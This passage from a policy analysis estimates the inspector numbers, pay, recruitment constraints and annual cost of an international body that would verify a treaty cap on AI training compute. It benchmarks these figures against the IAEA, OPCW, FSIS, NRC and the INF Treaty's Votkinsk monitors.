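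The table omits the training ceiling because changing it would change several inputs at once. With a ceiling of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP instead of 10<sup>24</sup>, a prohibited run on 65,000 H100-equivalents would take more than seven months. Inspectors would then only have to look for much larger thefts and much larger gaps in the workload records, so they would need almost no samples. Each of the 400 largest sites would need about 35 person-days of inspection a year, and the total would be about 325 inspectors. Permanent posts would also be unnecessary if inspectors could recognize a prohibited run during a visit, since every such run would overlap with at least one quarterly visit. The choice of ceiling could therefore affect the number of inspectors more than any input in the table.

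Growth in computing would also require more inspectors, even if nobody built another site. When capacity doubles, a prohibited run becomes half as large a share of the total, so inspectors have to check twice as many chips and workload records to have the same chance of finding it. The other steps of a visit stay about the same. By this calculation, twice the computing capacity in the same 480 buildings would need about 1,200 inspectors.

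### Common errors in such estimates

The table gives four mistakes that are easy to make with these numbers.

| Error | Calculation | Wrong result | Better estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing person-days by calendar-days | 39,700 ÷ 52 | 760 inspectors | 1,280 inspectors |
| Using the IAEA's average for the largest sites | 480 × 0.20 | 97 inspectors | 750 inspectors |
| Counting data centers without AI chips | 1,297 × 78 ÷ 50 | 2,020 inspectors | 620 inspectors for the 400 largest AI sites |
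| Forgetting support staff | 794 × 1 | 800 staff | 2,500 staff |

The first row assumes inspectors who travel as much as the IAEA's. The IAEA counts travel and rest in its inspectors' 52 days in the field, so each inspector has only about 31 days with access to sites. The 39,700 person-days of work should therefore be divided by 31, not 52. The IAEA's 10.5 calendar-days per site also include travel and rest, so dividing them by 31 gives 0.34 inspectors per site, which is two-thirds too many.

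The IAEA's average would still be a reasonable first guess for medium-sized data centers, which take 6 to 8 person-days a year to inspect with trusted instruments.

Synergy's count of 1,297 hyperscale sites is a precise and fairly recent basis for an estimate, but it includes an unknown number of sites without AI chips. Confirming which sites have no AI chips would take much less work than fully inspecting them all. If two inspectors spent one day at each site, the visits would take about 2,600 person-days, or a year's work for 52 inspectors.

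An estimate can also count support staff twice. Dividing all 848 members of the IAEA's department by 1,367 sites gives 0.62 people per site, which already includes analysts and technicians. Multiplying that figure by 3.1 to add support staff would wrongly triple the total.

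## Checking the estimate against other inspectorates, and staffing it

Other inspectorates range from one inspector for every 50 sites to 30 inspectors at a single factory. That range is too wide to be a useful check on the estimate of 800 to 5,000 inspectors for 480 data centers, since almost any number would fall inside it. Testing the estimate's inputs, such as how many days an inspector works on site, is more useful. By that test, 800 inspectors is probably somewhat low. The cap body could afford the inspectors but might struggle to find enough people who understand how engineers train AI models.

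### Inspectors per site

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, has about 100 inspectors, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. OPCW's *Programme Performance for the Year 2024* (2025) lists 121 professional posts in the inspections program, not all of them for inspectors, which is consistent with that figure. At the end of 2024, 5,072 chemical facilities were subject to inspection (OPCW, 2025).

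A footnote to *Article VII* mentions the US Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), which is far larger, with about 7,800 people inspecting some 6,800 meat plants, according to PolicyRisk, a secondary source. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) normally stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant. Thirty Americans watched one missile factory at Votkinsk under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty.

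| Inspectorate | Inspectors | Sites | Inspectors per site | Inspectors for 480 sites at that ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPCW, 2024 | About 100 | 5,072 | 0.02 | 10 |
| IAEA, 2023 | 275 | 1,367 | 0.20 | 97 |
| FSIS, recent | About 7,800 | About 6,800 | 1.1 | 550 |
| Cap body, trusted instruments | 794 | 480 | 1.7 | 794 |
| NRC residents | At least 2 per site | – | 2 or more | 960 or more |
| Cap body, permanent posts | About 5,000 | 480 | 10 | About 5,000 |
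| Votkinsk, from 1988 | 30 | 1 | 30 | 14,400 |

The OPCW and the IAEA are the closest parallels to periodic chip counting, because their inspectors travel to a site, compare it with a declaration and leave. Votkinsk is the closest parallel to continuous presence. FSIS and the NRC fall in between, since their inspectors work at the plant regularly but not all of them cover the whole night.

(Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate, is not in the table because a limited search found no current count of its inspectors. It would also be a poor independent check, since its inspectors often visit the same plants as the IAEA's.)

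With trusted instruments, the cap body would have eight times as many inspectors per site as the IAEA. But the IAEA inspects some sites much more intensively than its average suggests. Its inspectors made 31 inspections at four British facilities in one year, according to the *Safeguards annual report 2025* from ONR, the UK nuclear regulator. That is nearly eight per facility, almost twice the four visits a year assumed for a large data center.

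### What the OPCW's figures suggest

The OPCW can manage with so few inspectors because it goes decades without inspecting most plants. The convention sorts chemicials into three schedules. Schedule 1 includes the warfare agents themselves, while Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in large quantities. The next table shows the inspections of industrial and research sites in 2024.

| Type of site | Subject to inspection | Inspected in 2024 | Average interval at that rate | Inspector-days per inspection |
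|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 2.5 years | 21 |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 | 5.5 years | 18 |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 37 years | 10 |
| Other chemical production | 4,441 | 137 | 32 years | 8 |

Inspecting a data center once every 32 years would be useless if it could complete a prohibited run in 11 hours. The OPCW would need about 1,300 inspectors to visit all 5,072 sites once a year.

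The time per inspection is a better check. The 15 to 24 person-days estimated for a visit to a large data center are close to the 18 to 21 days the OPCW spends at its most sensitive sites. But the estimates of 3 to 4 person-days for a medium-sized data center and 2 for a small one may be too low, because even the OPCW's simplest inspections take about 8 inspector-days.

That makes little difference if owners consolidate their chips into large sites. If they didn't, and no visit took less than 8 person-days, covering all 21,400 places with trusted instruments would require about 4,100 inspectors instead of 1,560.

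The number of days per inspector also needs adjusting. OPCW inspectors spent 3,530 inspector-days on missions in 2024, or about 35 each. Some of the remaining time went into training, with 54 courses that year. The estimate of 794 inspectors assumes 50 days each, on the grounds that inspectors could live near the sites. If they worked from one headquarters and managed only 35 days, the cap body would need:

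**39,700 person-days ÷ 35 = 1,134 inspectors**

Using regional offices could therefore reduce the number of inspectors needed by more than 300. The OPCW also reduces travel through sequential missions, in which a team goes straight from one inspection to another. It carried out 54 of these in 2024, including 42 within a single country. Sequential missions would work well for data centers that are close together.

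Non-routine missions, such as those in Syria, took 820 of the OPCW's 3,530 days, or 23%. The cap estimate assigns 6% of its total to undeclared places, but that is 2,260 person-days, nearly three times what the OPCW used, so there is no strong reason to raise it.

The OPCW has fewer support staff per inspector than the IAEA. Its inspections and verification programs have 218 posts in total, or 2.2 per inspector, compared with the IAEA's 3.1. At the OPCW's ratio, an inspectorate with 794 inspectors would have a total staff of about 1,700 instead of 2,500.

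A cap body might need the larger number, because declarations create a lot of desk work. In 108 of the OPCW's 200 industry inspections in 2024, inspectors recommended adding information to the declaration. Three other visits were to plants that only appeared to be subject to inspection because of errors in their declarations.

Trade records were worse. Of the 807 transfers between member states large enough to require a declaration, 567 (70%) showed discrepancies, in a system that had been running for more than 25 years. If chip shipment records matched no better, analysts would have to work out which mismatches were clerical errors and which were smuggling.

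### Inspectors who live beside the site

Judging by Votkinsk, a permanent post at a data center might need more than the 10.3 people assumed. Thirty inspectors working 1,700 hours a year each could keep nearly six people on duty at all times. Tripling the staff per site would raise the total from about 5,000 inspectors to 14,400.

That is probably an upper limit. The 30 inspectors the INF Treaty allowed at the factory were a negotiated maximum, not a measure of how many the work required. With only one site to watch on each side, neither government had much reason to economize.

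The NRC's practice is closer to what the cap body might use during a transition. Two residents per site would mean 960 people for 480 data centers. They could count chips, witness repairs and respond to alarms during the day, but instruments would have to monitor the sites at night. The NRC also limits how long an inspector may stay at one plant, to keep residents from becoming too close to the people they inspect. Resident compute inspectors would need a similar rule.

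Data centers could copy a rule that applies to slaughterhouses. Federal law requires an inspector to be present during slaughter, so a plant without one has to stop, and its owner wants the inspector to turn up. If a data center could run only while inspectors or their instruments were working, its owner would lose money by obstructing them. A government that supported the owner could still ignore this rule, as it could any other.

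FSIS also shows that an inspectorate of 5,000 would not be unusually large. But FSIS recruits in one country, under one legal system, and does not need a foreign government's permission to send an inspector to work.

### Checking the pay figures

Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior machine-learning engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. They give no source for either range.

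The OPCW's job advertisements support the first one. They state an estimated monthly total, which varies with family status and the cost of living.

| Post | Year | Monthly pay | Yearly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector (P-3) | 2026 | $8,727 | $105,000 |
| Inspector leading missions (P-4, rehire) | 2024 | $9,962 | $120,000 |
| More senior post in the Inspectorate (P-4) | 2025 | $10,501 | $126,000 |
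| Director of Verification (D-2) | 2026 | $15,952 | $191,000 |

The first figure comes from OPCW's *Inspector (P-3)*, and the two P-4 figures come from copies of advertisements on the job board Impactpool, *Inspector (P-4) Rehire* and a later one. The IAEA uses the same grade system, so its pay is probably similar. International organizations' salaries are usually exempt from national income tax, which makes them worth more than the same salary at a company.

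The range for engineers is harder to confirm. It seems plausible for senior people at the leading AI companies, where much of the pay is in shares, but it should not be read as the going rate for everyone who can train a model. Even its lower end is nearly five times an OPCW inspector's pay and more than twice what the OPCW offers its director of verification. The OPCW advertised the director's post again to attract more candidates, according to its notice *Director, Verification (D-2) (Re-opened)*.

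### Which posts need an AI engineer

Most inspectors would not need to come from a frontier AI company. The next table divides the estimated 794 inspectors according to how long each step of a visit takes.

| Work | Inspectors | Suitable background |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing records, counting chips, checking seals and cameras | 325 | Data center technicians, auditors |
| Examining network and power | 105 | Network and electrical engineers |
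| Reviewing workload records | 320 | People who have trained large models |
| Visiting undeclared places | 45 | Mixed teams |

The OPCW already hires for separate specialties, advertising for analytical chemists, chemical production technologists, munitions specialists, and health and safety specialists. Someone from the police or armed forces can qualify as a munitions specialist without a degree if they have certified training and 11 years of relevant experience. A cap body could recruit experienced data center technicians in the same way.

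Copying all of the OPCW's requirements would be a mistake, though. It asks for at least five years of experience even from candidates with an advanced degree. In AI, that would exclude many of the people who know current training methods best.

The cost of the specialists depends on where they work. Paying 80 analysts at headquarters $1 million each a year would cost $80 million, while paying 320 traveling reviewers $500,000 each would cost $160 million. An organization with a budget of around $600 million, as estimated below, could afford either.

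Permanent posts would need far more specialists. If one person in each pair on duty had to understand AI training, the cap body would need about 2,500 such people. It could reduce this to 480 by assigning one specialist to each site and having the other inspectors call that person when something looked wrong. At night, though, the inspectors might wait hours for the specialist while a prohibited run continued.

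Money would not solve the problem unless the cap body could pay more than the usual scale allows. An analyst paid $1 million would earn five times as much as the OPCW's director of verification, which member states might find hard to accept. The cap body could hire contractors or borrow staff from AI companies, but a borrowed engineer might inspect their employer's competitors and would later return to a company that the body inspects.

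States that inspect each other have more freedom over pay, so the United States and China could each pay their own inspectors whatever they liked. Andersson Sundén and colleagues find that 95% of compliance mechanisms in two-state treaties use the parties' own inspectors, while 47% of those in treaties with more members use an international organization's inspectors. The choice between MIRI's two drafts therefore affects pay as well as the number of inspectors.

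A shortage of technical staff can also delay the systems inspectors depend on. The OPCW planned to have the new version of its industry declarations database 60% complete by the end of 2024, but reached only 40%, partly because of staffing constraints. It paused work on an analytics system for the same reason. A cap body would need a working chip register from its first months.

### Seven years and out

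OPCW professional staff can serve for no more than seven years. They start on a two-year contract, and the organization describes itself as "non-career". OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) acknowledges that the limit makes it hard to maintain the right mix of skills and experience.

Its members responded in November 2024 by authorizing the director-general to rehire former inspectors, and the OPCW reports that its work has noticeably improved as a result. In March 2025 the OPCW extended the option to other staff in exceptional cases (OPCW 2025). Each person can return only once, for another seven years, and no more than 20 rehired people can serve at a time.

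With the same seven-year limit, a cap body with 800 inspectors would have to replace about 114 a year, and one with 5,000 more than 700. In 2024 the OPCW took on one group of 11. If new compute inspectors needed a six-month course like the IAEA's, the course would take up 7% of their seven years.

The limit may make sense for some posts. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, so an engineer who left the industry seven years ago may not recognize how companies now train models. The skills needed to count chips stay current longer, so the cap body could offer the technicians who do that work a career and bring in engineers for two or three years. Short stays would, however, increase the risk that engineers do their work with a future employer in mind.

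Hiring is also slow. For the P-3 post advertised in 2026, applications closed on February 22 and the job was due to start on August 17. New OPCW inspectors then train for 12 weeks. At that pace, recruits would be ready about 260 days after applications closed, but under MIRI's drafts states have only 120 days to declare and consolidate their chips. The cap body would have to borrow its first inspectors from national governments or start hiring well before the treaty took effect.

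### Balancing nationalities

International organizations also have to consider where their staff come from. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the OPCW must hire mainly for efficiency, competence and integrity, but should also recruit from as many parts of the world as it can. In 2023, its members adopted a plan on geographical representation.

This would be difficult for the 320 workload reviewers, because much of the experience of training large models is in the United States and China. If no country could supply more than 10% of the reviewers, those two could provide only 64 between them, and the other 256 would have to come from elsewhere. Many suitable citizens of other countries work for American companies, so recruiting them would satisfy the rule but might not reassure China.

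Nationality matters less for technicians, who are easier to find in many countries and would see fewer secrets. Moving the workload review to headquarters would also help, since 80 specialists are easier to balance by nationality than 320. A state could still object to particular people reading its companies' records.

### The yearly cost

The next table multiplies the number of inspectors by the cost per inspector at the IAEA and the OPCW. The OPCW's adopted budget for 2026 allots €33.2 million of its €82.9 million total to verification (OPCW, 2025).

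| Basis for the cost | Cost per inspector | 800 inspectors | 1,100 inspectors | 5,000 inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPCW, verification only | €332,000 | €270 million | €370 million | €1.7 billion |
| IAEA safeguards, regular budget | €590,000 | €470 million | €650 million | €3.0 billion |
| IAEA safeguards, with voluntary contributions | €690,000 | €550 million | €760 million | €3.5 billion |
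| OPCW, whole budget | €829,000 | €660 million | €910 million | €4.1 billion |

The third row is a reasonable basis for a central estimate. The OPCW's verification budget leaves out much of the cost of running an organization, while its total budget includes aid and training for member states, which a cap body might not provide.

The estimates for 5,000 inspectors are probably too high, because they assume the usual share of support staff. If the organization had only the 6,700 staff estimated earlier, and each cost about €224,000, the average for the IAEA's safeguards department, the total would be €1.5 billion. None of these figures includes the initial cost of cameras and meters or premium pay for AI specialists.

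Using the IAEA's cost per site would give a much lower and misleading estimate. IAEA safeguards cost about €139,000 per site, including voluntary contributions, and at that rate 480 sites would cost €67 million. At €550 million, the cap body would spend more than €1.1 million per site.

Baker roughly estimated that inspection would cost no more than states now accept for nuclear safeguards. The central estimate here is almost three times what the IAEA spends. However, Baker assumed that secure mechanisms in the chips would do most of the checking.

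### Why inspection looks cheap

The chips cost far more than the inspectors. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, or about $31,000 each. At that price, 30 million H100-equivalents would cost about $940 billion, not counting buildings and power. The €550 million for inspectors is about $630 million at an assumed exchange rate of $1.15 to the euro.

| | 800 inspectors | 5,000 inspectors |
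|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of inspection | $630 million | $4.0 billion |
| Per large site | $1.3 million | $8.3 million |
| Per H100-equivalent | $21 | $132 |
| Share of the chips' yearly cost, if they last five years | 0.3% | 2.1% |

Newer chips provide more computing for the money, so $940 billion may be too high. If an H100-equivalent cost half as much, the shares would double to 0.7% and 4.2%. At the original price, even 14,400 inspectors, the number implied by Votkinsk's ratio, would cost about 6% of the chips' yearly cost.

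Losing the use of the chips would cost an owner more than inspection. A site with 65,000 H100-equivalents would hold about $2 billion of chips, which lose $1.1 million a day if their value is spread over five years. Switching the site off for just over a day would cost as much as a year of visits. Owners would have good reason to pay for extra inspectors if that kept their chips running.

### Why money might run short anyway

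Governments can be reluctant to pay even small amounts for inspection. The OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year from 2015 to 2019, but its members approved only 210 for 2026. India objected that the same budget could cover 241. At the 2024 average, the other 31 inspections would take about ten inspectors a year. When the OPCW's 193 member states adopted the budget, 32 of them were behind on their contributions.

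A cap body that relied on similar contributions could run short of money while inspecting some of the world's richest companies. Charging chip owners would avoid this, and $21 a year per H100-equivalent is a small fee for a chip that costs tens of thousands of dollars. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, states already reimburse the OPCW for checks on their chemical weapons and the plants that made them. Some of those states are also behind on their payments, so the cap body should probably collect its fees in advance.

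A fee could pay for the 800 inspectors, but it would not guarantee that they could be trained in seven months or allowed across a border. By May 2025, 28 years after the convention came into force, 49 OPCW member states still had not met the convention's requirement to give inspectors two-year multiple-entry visas, or had supplied incomplete information. Fifty-one had not named the airports or other points where inspectors may enter the country, which is also required. These duties are routine and cost almost nothing, but the OPCW warns that such gaps could seriously delay an urgent mission.

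A compute cap would depend on fewer countries, but much more on each one. The INF Treaty is somewhat encouraging, because the United States monitored a Soviet plant at Votkinsk and in return let Soviet inspectors monitor a plant in Utah that belonged to Hercules, a private company. But under that arrangement each side opened one factory to the other. Under a cap, the United States would have to admit far more inspectors than China would, since in May 2025 it had about five times as much of the computing power in Epoch AI's cluster dataset.
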